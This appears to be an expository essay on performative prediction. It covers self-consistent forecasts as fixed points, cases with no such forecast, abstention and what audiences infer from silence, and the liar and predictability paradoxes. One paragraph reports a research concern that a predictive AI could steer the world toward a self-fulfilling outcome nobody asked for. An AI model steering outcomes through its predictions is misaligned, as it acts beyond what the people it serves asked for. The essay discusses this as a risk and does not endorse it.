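# Abstention by predictors when no self-consistent prediction exists

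## Predictions that change what they predict, and when one can still come true

Some predictions change the events they are about. When a navigation service reports light traffic on a road, the report attracts drivers and the road fills. When a video platform predicts that a viewer will like a clip, it puts the clip at the top of the page, where the viewer is more likely to click on it. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) use both as examples of *performativity*, their term for a prediction's causal influence on its own target. In older terms from sociology and economics, the traffic report is a self-defeating prediction and the video recommendation is a self-fulfilling one.

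A forecaster who foresees how her prediction will influence the outcome can often allow for that influence and still be right. But sometimes every prediction she could give would make itself false. She can then decline to answer (*abstention*), answer at random, name a range or a condition, or publish a forecast she knows will fail. How good each option is depends on why she had no correct answer to give, and therefore on when a published prediction can still come true.

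### Private and announced predictions

The basic distinction comes from *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), in which the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani separated private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones, which may have some. "Public" is slightly misleading, because a forecast that one central banker hears in confidence can move a whole economy, while a newspaper forecast that nobody reads has no effect. To affect the outcome, a prediction has to reach someone whose behaviour can change it, and a prediction that does so is called an *announced prediction*.

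In a crop market, which is close to the case that Grunberg and Modigliani studied, growers plant more when they expect a high price, and the more they plant, the lower the price at harvest. In a simple example, the harvest price is 150 minus half the price the growers expect. Without a published prediction, they expect last year's price of 80, so the harvest price will be 110. An economist who predicts 110 privately will be right. If she publishes 110 and the growers believe her, the price will be 95. If she instead publishes 100 and they believe her, the price will be 150 − 50 = 100, so her prediction will be correct, though it would have been wrong if she had kept it private.

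The rule "150 minus half the announced price" is an example of a *reaction function*. For each prediction p that the forecaster might announce, the reaction function R gives the outcome R(p) that would follow, or, if the question is whether some event will happen, the probability of the event. A prediction is *self-consistent* if it is still correct after its announcement, that is, if

p = R(p).

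Mathematicians call such a p a fixed point of R. For an eclipse, the reaction function is flat because the outcome is the same whatever astronomers announce, and that outcome is the only fixed point. An ordinary correct forecast is therefore a special case of a self-consistent one.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give the same definition in terms of causal models. Their forecast F is a whole probability distribution for the outcome Y, and it is correct if F = P(Y | do(F)). The "do" stands for an intervention, so the right-hand side is the distribution Y would have if someone set the forecast to F. Ordinary conditional probability would not isolate the forecast's effect. For example, gloomy economic forecasts tend to come in bad years, so a correlation between forecast and outcome would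 mix the effect of the forecast with the effect of the bad year.

### Morgenstern's doubt and the replies of 1954

According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, Oskar Morgenstern, the economist who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, argued in his 1928 habilitation thesis that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would set off economic activity that invalidated it. He thought this problem was fundamental to predictions about society but did not affect forecasts of natural events.

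The doubt comes from a regress. The economist sees that a prediction of 110 will fail and corrects it to 95. Growers who hear 95 bring about 102.5, so she corrects again, and the growers respond again. Morgenstern used Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty as an example. Holmes plans to take the train to Dover, but Moriarty will expect this and wait for him there, so Holmes had better get off at an earlier station. Moriarty can foresee that too, so Dover becomes the better choice again, and so on without end.

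Two replies appeared in 1954, one by Grunberg and Modigliani about prices and one by Herbert Simon about elections. A published election forecast may draw voters to the leading side (the *bandwagon effect*) or to the trailing one (the *underdog effect*). Both replies used a fixed-point theorem from topology to show that a forecast can alter events and still come true, provided the outcome is bounded and depends continuously on the forecast. According to Palacio-Vera's *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (2023), Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction are those of private prediction. They thought that if one can work out what would happen if the forecast were kept private, publishing it adds no further obstacle in principle.

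Their theorem establishes that there is a number that is right the first time anyone publishes it, but a series of failed forecasts need not lead to that number. The philosopher Roger BuckMisread the theorem in 1963 as a claim about the regress, as if the forecaster would catch up with her audience after enough failed corrections, and the two economists corrected him in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965). In the crop market above, the corrections do close in on 100 (110, 95, 102.5, 98.75 and so on), because each error is half the size of the one before. But if the harvest price is 300 minus twice the expected price, the corrections run 110, 80, 140, 20, 260, moving further from 100 each time, even though 100 is still the self-consistent price (300 − 200 = 100).

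The proofs strongly influenced economics. John Muth built on them in 1961 when he introduced rational expectations, the assumption that people's forecasts match the predictions of the economist's own model. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) notes that both Modigliani and Simon thought poorly of the theory that grew out of their result.

### Why a continuous reaction always leaves a correct answer

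For a single quantity between 0 and 1, such as a probability or a vote share, the proof needs only a simple drawing. The announced prediction p runs along the bottom edge of a unit square, and the outcome R(p) runs up the side. Prediction and outcome are equal on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, so a self-consistent prediction is a point where the graph of R meets that diagonal.

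At p = 0, the graph of R is on or above the diagonal, because no outcome is below 0. At p = 1, it is on or below the diagonal, because no outcome is above 1. If R is continuous, the graph must therefore touch the diagonal somewhere, and at that point R(p) = p. To prove this, let g(p) = R(p) − p. Then g is continuous, with g(0) ≥ 0 and g(1) ≤ 0, so by the intermediate value theorem g(p) = 0 for some p between 0 and 1, inclusive. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner credit the picture to Simon.

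Many forecasts have several parts, such as the vote shares of three parties or the prices of forty goods. For these the 1954 papers needed Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, named after the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer:

*If K is a non-empty, closed, bounded and convex set in n-dimensional space, and R is a continuous function from K to K, then K contains at least one point p with R(p) = p.*

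A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The possible vote shares of three parties form a triangle, which meets all the conditions. The set of possible probabilities for any finite list of outcomes also meets them. The theorem fails if any one of the conditions is dropped. On the entire number line, which is unbounded, the function R(p) = p + 1 moves every point. On the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, a set that is not closed, R(p) = p/2 moves every point because its only possible fixed point, 0, is not in the set. A flat ring is not convex, because of its hole, and a quarter turn moves every point in it. The epidemic example below shows what happens without continuity.

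The theorem guarantees that a self-consistent forecast exists but gives no efficient way to find it, a gap that Perdomo (2025) aims to close in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster also needs to know the whole of R, including how far people will believe her, and that each degree of belief has its own self-consistent forecast. In the crop market, for example, if the growers expect a price halfway between last year's 80 and the economist's announcement p, the harvest price becomes 130 − p/4 and the self-consistent announcement moves from 100 to 104. An economist who overrates her credibility and publishes 100 will see a price of 105. By contrast, *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) finds that a forecaster who is certain of the reaction and is penalized by the square of her error does best to correct for the reaction in full,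 and her forecast is then unbiased. That describes the economist who publishes 100 to growers who believe her completely.

Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, later extended the question from a single market to a general model of exchange under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Continuity therefore has to be checked in each case rather than inferred from the economy's lack of obvious oddities.

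### A reaction that jumps: the threshold example

Suppose health authorities take measures if the announced probability of an epidemic is above 1/2, and otherwise do nothing. The measures always prevent the epidemic, and without them it always happens. Boeken and colleagues use this case, with Covid-19 and social distancing in mind, as a simplified version of what some writers call the prophet's dilemma.

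A forecaster who announces 90% prompts the measures, and no epidemic follows. If she announces 30%, the authorities sit still and the epidemic comes. An announcement of exactly 50% does not exceed the threshold, so the epidemic comes in that case too. The reaction function is

R(p) = 1 if p ≤ 1/2, and R(p) = 0 if p > 1/2.

No announcement works, because R takes only the values 0 and 1, so a self-consistent p would have to be 0 or 1, but R(0) = 1 and R(1) = 0. On the square, the graph of R runs along the top edge to the middle and then along the bottom edge, and the diagonal passes through the gap.

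The error is also large. An announced probability at or below 1/2 is too low by at least 1/2, and one above 1/2 is too high by more than 1/2. Some other reactions without a fixed point allow much smaller errors. Boeken and colleagues give a second construction, with two different distributions P₀ and P₁, in which the outcome follows P₁ unless the forecaster announces P₁ itself, in which case it follows P₀. No forecast is correct, but where the possible forecasts form a continuum, she can announce one very close to P₁ and be wrong by only that small difference, so the lack of a fixed point matters much less in practice than in the first case.

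The direction of the jump also matters. If the threshold example is reversed, so that an announced probability above 1/2 causes the event and anything lower prevents it, the graph still jumps at 1/2, but 0 and 1 are both self-consistent. A reaction function R on the unit interval that never falls always has a fixed point, even if it jumps. To prove this, let s be the least upper bound of the set of announcements p with R(p) ≥ p, which includes 0. For every p in the set, R(s) ≥ R(p) ≥ p because R never falls, and so R(s) ≥ s. Applying R again gives R(R(s)) ≥ R(s), so R(s) is also in the set and R(s) ≤ s. Hence R(s) = s. A single quantity can lack a self-consistent forecast only if the audience's reaction somewhere drops abruptly as the announced value rises.

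The sociologist Richard Henshel argued in 1995 that the continuous reactions assumed in the 1954 proofs don't match how societies work, so the theorem rarely applies, an objection recorded in *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance*. The objection has some merit, because people in charge of schools, hospitals or budgets often decide by a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) identifies such cutoffs as a common source of discontinuity. Its real-world case comes from public schools in Wisconsin, where a student's likelihood of graduating jumps when the predicted score falls below a cutoff. The same paper gives a small mathematical example in which one model has the least error but no model is *stable*, meaning that none remains the best fit to the data its own use produces. Similarly, in the threshold example, announcing exactly 1/2 gives the smallest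 possible error, but that error is not zero.

A defender of the 1954 result can reply that real authorities do not go from never acting to always acting at a single threshold. Suppose that they never act on an announced probability below 49%, always act above 51%, and in between act with a probability that rises steadily from 0 to 1. Then R is continuous and 50% is self-consistent, since authorities who hear it are as likely to act as not. But the forecaster has to be very exact. If she announces 50.5%, the probability of an epidemic falls to 25%. If she has misplaced the band by one point, so that it really runs from 50% to 52%, her announcement of 50% makes the epidemic certain. When a reaction is this steep, the theorem still guarantees that a self-consistent forecast exists, but only a forecaster with near-perfect knowledge of her audience could give it. So I would not put much weight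 on whether a reaction is discontinuous or merely very steep.

### A question with too few answers: the election

A forecaster can also run out of correct answers when nothing in the audience's behaviour jumps, because the question lets her say too little. Two candidates, A and B, stand for election, and the voters have some sympathy for whoever is behind. If the forecaster announces a vote share p for A, the share that A then receives is

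R(p) = 0.51 − 0.4(p − 0.5).

If the announced forecast is a tie, A gets 51% of the vote, and each further point announced for A lowers that result by 0.4 points. The size of the effect is invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Election researchers are familiar with the idea that voters react to polls in both directions. In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues trace the bandwagon effect to heuristic thinking and the underdog effect to a concern for fairness, and report that the literature is divided on the strength of both.

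Now a newspaper asks the forecaster to name the winner. Voters who read "A will win" assume A is at about 60%, and voters who read "B will win" assume A is at about 40%.

| Announcement | Share for A that voters hear | Share for A that follows | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A will win" | 60% | 47% | B |
| "B will win" | 40% | 55% | A |
| "A will get 50.7%" | 50.7% | 50.7% | A |

Naming either candidate elects the other. Yet R is a straight line, so it is continuous, and it has a fixed point. Setting p = 0.51 − 0.4(p − 0.5) gives 1.4p = 0.71, so p is about 0.507. A forecaster who may announce a share can announce 50.7% and be right, and A wins, as her forecast implies. The one-word forecast failed because voters read an exaggerated margin into it. Brouwer's theorem does not apply to that forecast because the permitted answers are two separate points, which do not form a convex set, and a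 function that swaps two points has no fixed point.

A more detailed forecast helps only if the detail is of the right kind. Suppose the forecaster announces a probability p that A will win, and voters, as people do, mistake it for a vote share. A wins if R(p) is above one half, which happens when p is below 0.525. Any announced probability below 52.5% therefore makes A's victory certain, and any higher one makes it impossible. At exactly 52.5% the vote is tied, and a coin toss would give A a 50% chance, so no announced probability is correct. The same electorate does have a self-consistent vote share, because its sympathy for the underdog varies smoothly with the announced figure, whereas A's chance of winning jumps from 0 to 1 as A's share passes one half.

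Simon's proof treats vote shares as continuous, but votes come in whole numbers, so an exact self-consistent forecast may not exist. Suppose there are 999 voters, the forecaster announces a whole number of votes for A, and A receives the whole number nearest to what the formula gives. If she announces 506 votes or fewer, A gets at least 507. If she announces 507 or more, A gets at most 506. No exact count is self-consistent, for the same reason as in the epidemic, but 506 and 507 each miss by only one vote. With large electorates and mild reactions, the continuous proof is therefore off by about one vote, which hardly seems enough to revive Morgenstern's doubt. With a single voter who has decided to do the opposite of whatever he hears, an error of one vote gets the entire result wrong.

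Changing the question can also solve the epidemic forecaster's problem. Boeken and colleagues have her make separate forecasts of the epidemic with and without measures. A finer scale of probabilities would not help, because she could already use any number from 0 to 1.

### The perverse donor, or a correct answer at the edge

A bounded range can supply an unexpected fixed point. Suppose a donor has written your charity a cheque for £1,000,000 and could give up to £2,000,000. He asks you to predict the amount, then tears up the cheque and writes a new one for £1 less than your prediction, though never for less than £0. If you predict £1,000,000, you get £999,999 and your prediction is false. The same happens with every other positive sum. Only a prediction of £0 comes true, because he can't go any lower.

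If a more generous donor instead adds £1 to your prediction, up to his limit of £2,000,000, the only correct prediction is £2,000,000. In both cases the reaction function is continuous and the range is closed and bounded, so the theorem guarantees a fixed point. That point depends on where the range ends, not on the amount of the donor's original cheque or the size of his adjustment. A donor who subtracts a penny produces the same fixed point. If the first donor can also fine you up to £5,000,000, the only accurate prediction is that you will pay him £5,000,000.

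Without a limit there would be no fixed point, as with R(p) = p + 1 on the entire number line. Even with a limit, there may be no fixed point if the outcome can jump. Suppose the generous donor still adds £1, but gives nothing to anyone who predicts more than £1,999,999. Any prediction up to that sum is £1 too low, and any prediction above it is too high by nearly £2,000,000 or more, so the single correct answer at the top of the range is gone.

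Donors of this kind are rare because most outcomes have other causes that hold them roughly in place. R is then fairly flat, and its fixed point lies near what would have happened without a prediction. This donor's gift instead follows the prediction pound for pound, so a tiny constant shift is enough to move the fixed point to the end of the scale. Self-consistency requires only that the forecast match the outcome, which may be bad or very different from what would have happened if the predictor had said nothing. If someone predicts £0 to the first donor, the prediction is correct and he gives nothing, whereas a prediction of £1,000,000 would be wrong by a pound and he would give £999,999.

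### No self-consistent prediction, and more than one

In the opposite of the prophet's dilemma, more than one prediction would come true. Suppose that 5% of a bank's depositors will withdraw their savings if they hear a forecast below 30%, and that 95% will if they hear a forecast of 30% or more. A forecaster would be right if she announced either 5% or 95%, but announcing 95% would cause the bank run she predicted.

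Palacio-Vera connects the difference to the make-up of the audience. He calls people who do the opposite of what they expect from others "hermits", such as drivers who avoid a jam, and people who do the same as others "trackers", such as depositors in a bank run. In his model, people also revise their expectations after each error. When a significant proportion of them are hermits, a correct public prediction is possible if a correct private one is. When everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, she can be right in public even if she could not have been right in private, because people will do what she announces.

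For a single quantity, if R never rises, then R(p) − p falls strictly as p grows and can be zero at most once. The forecaster then has at most one correct answer, and she has none only if R jumps. If R never falls, she has at least one correct answer, by the argument above, and may have many. So she can have several correct answers only if R rises somewhere, meaning the audience moves with the forecast over some part of the range, and she can have none only if the audience moves against the forecast somewhere.

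In the 1980s, economists again encountered cases with more than one self-consistent prediction. They called them "sunspot" equilibria, in which an economy has several possible outcomes and shared expectations determine which one occurs. More recently, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) discusses AI systems trained to predict, including an imagined model that forecasts share prices for people who trade on its forecasts. If the model predicts a fall in the market, the prediction can cause a sell-off that makes it accurate. The paper describes a risk that the model, by settling on one fixed point among several, steers the world towards an outcome that nobody asked for. Seeing how bad the predicted outcome is would not always help people avoid it, since each trader who expects a crash may still have good reason to sell.

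When several predictions are self-consistent, a forecaster can be accurate by announcing any of them, so she has to choose on other grounds, such as which outcome is better. She may also prefer to stay silent to avoid making that choice. When no prediction is self-consistent, a forecaster who must never be wrong cannot answer the question as long as it and its permitted answers stay the same.

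## What it is to abstain, and what silence itself brings about

A forecaster who must never be wrong can avoid error on a question with no self-consistent answer if she has one more option. Let A be the set of answers that the question permits, such as the numbers from 0 to 1. She may choose any member of A or the extra output ∅, which means "no forecast". To abstain is to choose ∅ when asked a question.

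Machine learning has long used models that can abstain. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) defines such a model as a function m from inputs x to Y ∪ {∅}, where Y is the set of possible predictions and ∅ means abstention. A predictor h computes h(x), and a *rejector* determines whether the model outputs h(x) or ∅. This is enough for classifying scans, because the model's output doesn't affect whether a patient has a tumour. But an announced prediction can change the outcome, and so can abstaining, so the reaction function R also needs a value for ∅. This value, the *silent baseline* R(∅), is the outcome (or its probability) that follows abstention.

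In the crop market, the harvest price is 110 when growers hear no forecast, so R(∅) = 110. In the perverse donor example, the donor has already written his cheque, so R(∅) = £1,000,000. In the threshold example, the authorities take measures only if an announced probability exceeds 1/2. Without an announcement they take none, so the epidemic is certain and R(∅) = 1.

The rest of the reaction function does not determine the silent baseline. Suppose the authorities took measures by default and dropped them only if the forecaster published a probability of 1/2 or less. Every announced number would have the same effect as before, so there would still be no self-consistent forecast. But silence would now leave the measures in place and prevent the epidemic, making R(∅) equal to 0.

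Announcing the silent baseline is different from abstaining. Some researchers who want AI systems that only answer questions have proposed asking them how likely an event is, assuming the answer never has any effect. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that this assumption is false as soon as someone reads the answer, which then describes the wrong world. In the threshold example, the answer would be 100%, and the authorities who read it would prevent the epidemic. The silent baseline is a self-consistent forecast only if R(R(∅)) = R(∅), meaning that publishing it leads to the same outcome as silence.

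### The rule and what can be said for it

With ∅ available, a forecaster can follow this rule:

*Answer if and only if a self-consistent prediction exists. Otherwise, give no forecast.*

If she knows R, the rule makes her a *sound predictor*, one whose answers are guaranteed to be correct. A forecaster who never answers is also sound. *Bounded-Abstention Multi-horizon Time series Forecasting* (Stradiotti, Devos and colleagues, 2026) rules this out by requiring a minimum *coverage*, the share of cases in which the forecaster answers.

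A sound predictor cannot answer a question that has no self-consistent prediction. A forecaster who follows the rule answers every other question, so no sound predictor can answer more questions than she does, provided that audiences react only to what a forecaster announces. The number she can answer depends on her audiences. She can answer every question about eclipses, but if the authorities always behave as in the threshold example, she can answer none about epidemics. She is therefore not a *total predictor*, one that gives a substantive answer to every question in its domain.

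### Five things that people call abstaining

The word "abstain" covers several kinds of conduct that differ in what the audience receives. In the threshold example they look like this:

| What the forecaster does | What the authorities receive | Could it be false? |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | Nothing | No |
| Says "no forecast" | A refusal | No |
| Says that no forecast would hold | A claim about their own reactions | Yes |
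| Writes down "100%" and locks it away | Nothing, or a refusal | The hidden forecast could be |
| Is still calculating at the deadline | Nothing | No |

If the authorities expect a bulletin every Monday, they will notice a missing one much as they would notice one that said "no forecast". The missing bulletin is more ambiguous, because the forecaster may be ill. If the authorities expect nothing from her, her silence has no effect, but saying "no forecast" might make them wonder why she raised the subject.

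The statement that no forecast would hold means that R(p) ≠ p for every permitted p. In the threshold example this is true, and the authorities can deduce from it that an epidemic is coming and that measures would prevent it. If no epidemic threatened, a forecast of 0% would be correct whatever they did, and if an epidemic were unstoppable, a forecast of 100% would be correct.

They can also make the claim false. Suppose they are annoyed to hear that their threshold has made forecasting impossible, so they abolish it and take measures in every case. The probability of an epidemic is then 0 whatever she announces, so a forecast of 0% is now self-consistent, and announcing her claim has made it false. Saying only "no forecast" doesn't carry this risk.

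A forecaster who keeps a forecast of 100% secret has made a private prediction. In the threshold example, that prediction will be correct, because the epidemic occurs when she publishes nothing.

A forecaster who is still calculating hasn't decided anything. If she keeps correcting her forecast in the threshold example, as the economist did in the crop market, she will go from 100% to 0% and back to 100%. Unless she notices the cycle and stops, she will never produce an output, not even ∅. Someone waiting for her answer can't tell whether she will ever give one.

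### Not knowing, and knowing but being unable to say

Most forecasters who decline to answer do so because they don't know. Hendrickx and colleagues divide these cases into two types. In *ambiguity rejection*, the model abstains where it cannot recover the true relation between input and outcome. The same input may lead to different outcomes, as when the same symptoms accompany an illness in some patients but not in others. Or the model may be too simple, as when it draws a straight line between two groups whose real boundary is curved. More data of the same kind doesn't help in either case. In *novelty rejection*, the model abstains because the input is too unlike its training data, perhaps because a sensor has broken.

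A model often abstains when a measure of its confidence falls below a threshold. As *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes, a higher threshold brings fewer errors but more refusals. Abstention can also be partial. In an example from Stradiotti and colleagues, a model forecasts an athlete's next few seasons but not the end of the career, because athletes decline with age at very different rates.

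The epidemic forecaster has none of these problems. She knows the whole reaction function, and she knows that the epidemic is certain if she stays silent. She abstains because of *instability*, meaning that announcing any answer would make it false. Better information can't help her, as it would an ignorant forecaster. But she could write "100%" in a sealed envelope and be right, while an ignorant forecaster wouldn't know what to write.

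A rejector designed to detect ignorance will therefore miss instability. Suppose a model is trained on past outbreaks that all became epidemics because the authorities had no forecasts to act on. Given a new outbreak of the same kind, it will predict an epidemic confidently enough to pass any reasonable threshold. The authorities will then act on the forecast, which will make it wrong. Hendrickx and colleagues define an ideal rejector that measures how far the model's prediction lies from the true relation between input and outcome, but they treat that relation as fixed. To detect instability, a rejector would have to compare each candidate prediction p with R(p). In the threshold example, there would also be no trade-off to adjust, because every available prediction is wrong by at least 1/2.

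A forecaster may have a self-consistent forecast only because she lacks information. Suppose she knows that the authorities act when her forecast of an epidemic exceeds some threshold, and she considers every threshold between 0 and 1 equally likely. If she announces p, the probability that p exceeds the threshold is p, so on her evidence the probability of an epidemic is 1 − p. Her forecast matches this estimate when p = 1/2, so she can announce 50%. If she then learns that the threshold is exactly 1/2, she no longer has a self-consistent forecast.

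Some machine learning models also abstain when their confidence is high. The classifier in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana et al., 2025) checks its predictions for signs of discrimination, for instance by comparing a person with similar people from a more favoured group. If a prediction looks unfair, the classifier can pass the case to a human reviewer even when its confidence is high. Like the epidemic forecaster, it abstains for a reason other than uncertainty. But announcing an unfair prediction would not make it false, so unfairness is a separate reason to abstain, alongside ignorance and instability.

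### What an audience can infer from silence

A forecaster who announces "no forecast" makes no claim about the outcome, so no outcome can prove her wrong. But an audience that knows her rule for abstaining can infer why she abstained. Database researchers have studied this kind of inference closely, because a database that protects confidential facts must sometimes refuse to answer.

In *Query Auditing*, Shmatikov gives an example he credits to Kobbi Nissim. A database holds three secret numbers, and an auditor refuses any question whose answer would reveal one of them. A user asks for their sum and receives 15. He then asks for the largest, and the auditor refuses. If the largest were 7, the user would not know which number it was, so the auditor would have answered. The auditor would refuse only if the largest were 5, because three numbers that add up to 15 and do not exceed 5 must all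 be 5. The user therefore learns all three numbers from the refusal.

The same thing happens with yes-or-no questions. In *Refusal in Incomplete Databases*, Biskup and Weibert consider a database that may reveal that a job applicant is healthy but not that an applicant has cancer. If it refused to answer only about applicants with cancer, every refusal would reveal the illness, so it has to refuse about healthy applicants too. Even a truthful "don't know" can be unsafe if the user can infer the secret from the missing entry. Biskup and Weibert therefore make the database refuse more often than seems necessary. They add three further conditions for refusal and prove that, under their assumptions, fewer would not be enough.

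Now consider an analyst who publishes the probability that a bank will fail this year. The numbers are invented. Out of 150 banks, 135 are healthy, and each of these has a 1% chance of failing whatever she publishes. The other 15 are fragile. If she publishes a probability of 20% or less for a fragile bank, its depositors stay calm, the central bank does nothing, and the chance of failure is 30%. If she publishes more than 20%, the law obliges the central bank to lend, which reassures the depositors and cuts the chance to 5%. So for a fragile bank

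R(p) = 30% if p ≤ 20%, and R(p) = 5% if p > 20%.

No forecast for a fragile bank is self-consistent, because publishing 30% would make the actual probability 5%, and publishing 5% would make it 30%. The analyst follows the rule, so she publishes 1% for each healthy bank and gives no forecast for the fragile ones.

If the depositors don't know her rule, they ignore her silence, and a fragile bank has a 30% chance of failing. Now suppose they know the rule and withdraw their money whenever they think the risk is above 20%. When she gives no forecast for their bank, they conclude that it is fragile, put the risk at 30%, and withdraw their savings. The run raises the chance of failure to, say, 95%. The central bank doesn't lend, because no forecast above 20% has been published.

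The analyst has said nothing false, but her silence has done more damage than any false forecast could have. If she had published 25%, the chance of failure would have been 5%, and she would have been wrong by 20 percentage points. Whether a forecaster should accept such an error for the sake of its effects depends on both scores and consequences, but her accuracy record would not include the harm her silence caused.

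Her private forecast must also allow for the run. If she seals a figure of 30% in an envelope because that is the risk when depositors are undisturbed, she will be wrong, since her silence raises the risk to 95%. A prediction that nobody hears has no influence, but the audience may still react to not hearing one. Heitzig, who writes refusal as the empty set, treats the audience's reaction to it as the baseline without information. That is right only if the audience learns nothing from a refusal, and these depositors do learn something from it.

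Biskup and Weibert's remedy works here too. Suppose the analyst also gives no forecast for nine healthy banks chosen by lot. She is now silent about 24 banks, of which 15 are fragile. To a depositor at one of them, the risk is

(9 × 1% + 15 × 30%) / 24 ≈ 19%,

which is below 20%, so the depositors stay and the fragile banks keep their 30% chance of failure. Her coverage falls from 90% (135 banks) to 84% (126 banks). The nine extra silences break the rule, since she had a correct answer for each of those banks. A stricter method, which Shmatikov describes under the name *simulatable auditing*, bases each refusal only on what the audience already knows. The analyst might, for example, refuse to discuss any bank below a certain size. Depositors could then have predicted her silence themselves and would learn nothing from it, but she would also have to stay silent about every healthy bank of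 that size.

An inference from silence can also do good. In the threshold example, authorities who know the forecaster's rule can deduce from "no forecast" that a preventable epidemic is coming. If they act on this deduction, and not only on published numbers, they will take measures. The silent baseline then falls from 1 to 0, and her silence prevents the epidemic, as a false forecast of 100% would have. In both examples R(∅) depends on what the audience believes about her rule, so she can't calculate it from the audience's habits alone.

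### The strengthened liar

Philosophers have tried a similar escape from the liar paradox. If the sentence "This sentence is false" is true, then it is false, and if it is false, then it is true. Each truth value leads to the other, just as predicting "A will win" led to B winning in the election, and vice versa. An obvious response is to deny that every sentence must be true or false, and to place this one in a *truth-value gap*, where it is neither, much as ∅ lets the forecaster predict neither winner.

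Kripke's *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975) developed this idea into a formal theory and suggested that a paradoxical sentence may fail to make a statement. It also showed that such sentences can't be recognised by their form. Suppose Jones says that most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false, which is normally an unremarkable claim. Suppose also that this is all Jones says about Watergate, and that Nixon's assertions are evenly divided between true and false except for one more: "Everything Jones says about Watergate is true." If Jones is right, that last assertion must be false, so Jones is wrong. If Jones is wrong, it must be true, so Jones is right. Jones's sentence is paradoxical only because of what Nixon happened to say. Similarly, whether a forecasting question such as "Will there be an epidemic?" has a self-consistent answer can depend on the audience.

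The strengthened liar, "This sentence is not true," is a problem for the view that liar sentences fall in a gap between true and false. Suppose it is neither true nor false. Then it is not true, which is what it says, so it seems to be true after all. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) explains, "not true" covers both false sentences and those in the gap, so giving up the principle that every sentence is true or false doesn't remove the contradiction. A defender of gaps can reply that "not true" is itself neither true nor false when applied to such a sentence, but then has trouble stating that the sentence is in a gap. Gaifman (1992), who credits the name "strengthened liar" to Bas van Fraassen, locates the difficulty in expressing our conclusion that the sentence isn't true, which we seem unable to do without repeating the sentence or using an equivalent one.

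One can try the same trick on a forecaster by asking her, "Will you fail to answer 'yes' to this question?" If she answers "yes", she hasn't failed to, so her answer is false. If she answers "no", she has failed to answer "yes", so that answer is false too. If she abstains, she has also failed to answer "yes", so the correct answer was "yes". So far this parallels the strengthened liar, since the question covers her third option just as "not true" covers the gap.

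The forecaster's abstention doesn't lead to a contradiction, because she has made no claim about the outcome. A bystander can truthfully say "She will not answer yes," but she can't announce this herself. She has missed a correct answer without giving a wrong one. A philosopher who says the liar sentence is neither true nor false, by contrast, is making a claim about the sentence, and the paradox challenges that claim.

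A forecaster loses this protection if her silence comes to stand for an answer. If a weather service promises to warn sailors of every storm, a day without a warning amounts to a forecast of no storm, which is false if a storm comes. If the epidemic forecaster has agreed with the authorities that her silence means "an epidemic will come", then her silence is a forecast of 100%. It triggers the measures that prevent the epidemic, and so it is false. To abstain, she would need a new output that the authorities don't read that way. The bank analyst has no such agreement with the depositors. If they conclude from her silence that their bank will fail, and it survives, they were wrong, but she made no false forecast.

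## The argument from the agent who does the opposite of what is predicted

A *contrarian* is a person or device that learns the prediction about itself and does the opposite. Contrarians are easy to build, yet they seem to clash with determinism, the thesis that the state of the world at any one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that could calculate the whole future from the laws and the position and motion of every particle. If this intelligence had to tell a contrarian what he was about to do, its prediction would seem to be both right, because it was calculated from complete knowledge, and wrong, because the contrarian would do the opposite. Philosophers call this the *paradox of predictability*.

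### The premises

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, give a bare version of the paradox. At time t₀, someone asks a predictor how a certain man will vote in a referendum at t₂. His vote A will be 0 or 1. The predictor has to print its prediction P, also 0 or 1, at a set time t₁ before the vote, and it succeeds if P = A. The argument has four premises:

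1. *Determinism.* The state of the world at t₀ and the laws of nature fix every later state.
2. *Knowledge.* The predictor, which is part of this world, knows that state and those laws, and can calculate as fast and as precisely as it likes.
3. *Announcement.* The voter learns P before he votes.
4. *Contrariness.* If the voter learns P, he votes the other way, so A = 1 − P.

The reaction function swaps the two permitted answers, 0 and 1, as it did for the forecaster who had to name the winner of an election. A correct prediction P would therefore have to satisfy P = 1 − P, which neither answer does.

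An agent doesn't need free will, or even a mind, to do the opposite of what is predicted. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a red and a green light that flashes green when given the prediction "red" and red when given "green". A short deterministic program can do the same.

But determinism and the predictor's knowledge together seem to guarantee a correct answer. The state of the world at t₀ entails the vote, the predictor can work out whatever that state entails, and it can print the result. Writers on the paradox disagree about which of these claims to reject.

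### A contrarian who does his own calculations

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), Scriven described a contrarian who does not need to be told the prediction. The contrarian has the same information and powers of calculation as the predictor, so he can work out what the predictor will conclude and then do the opposite. Scriven inferred that the available information implies either a false prediction or none. He therefore gave up the idea that the information determines the choice, and thought he had found something essentially unpredictable in human behaviour.

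Rummens and Cuypers agree that the predictor fails but reject this explanation. Suppose a predictor prints 0 by default when it can find no solution. Anyone who knows this, including the predictor, can infer that the voter will hear 0 and vote 1. The information therefore implies the right answer, but the predictor can't print it without making it wrong. In their view, Scriven confused what the information implies with what a particular predictor can derive and print, since printing is a physical act with effects of its own.

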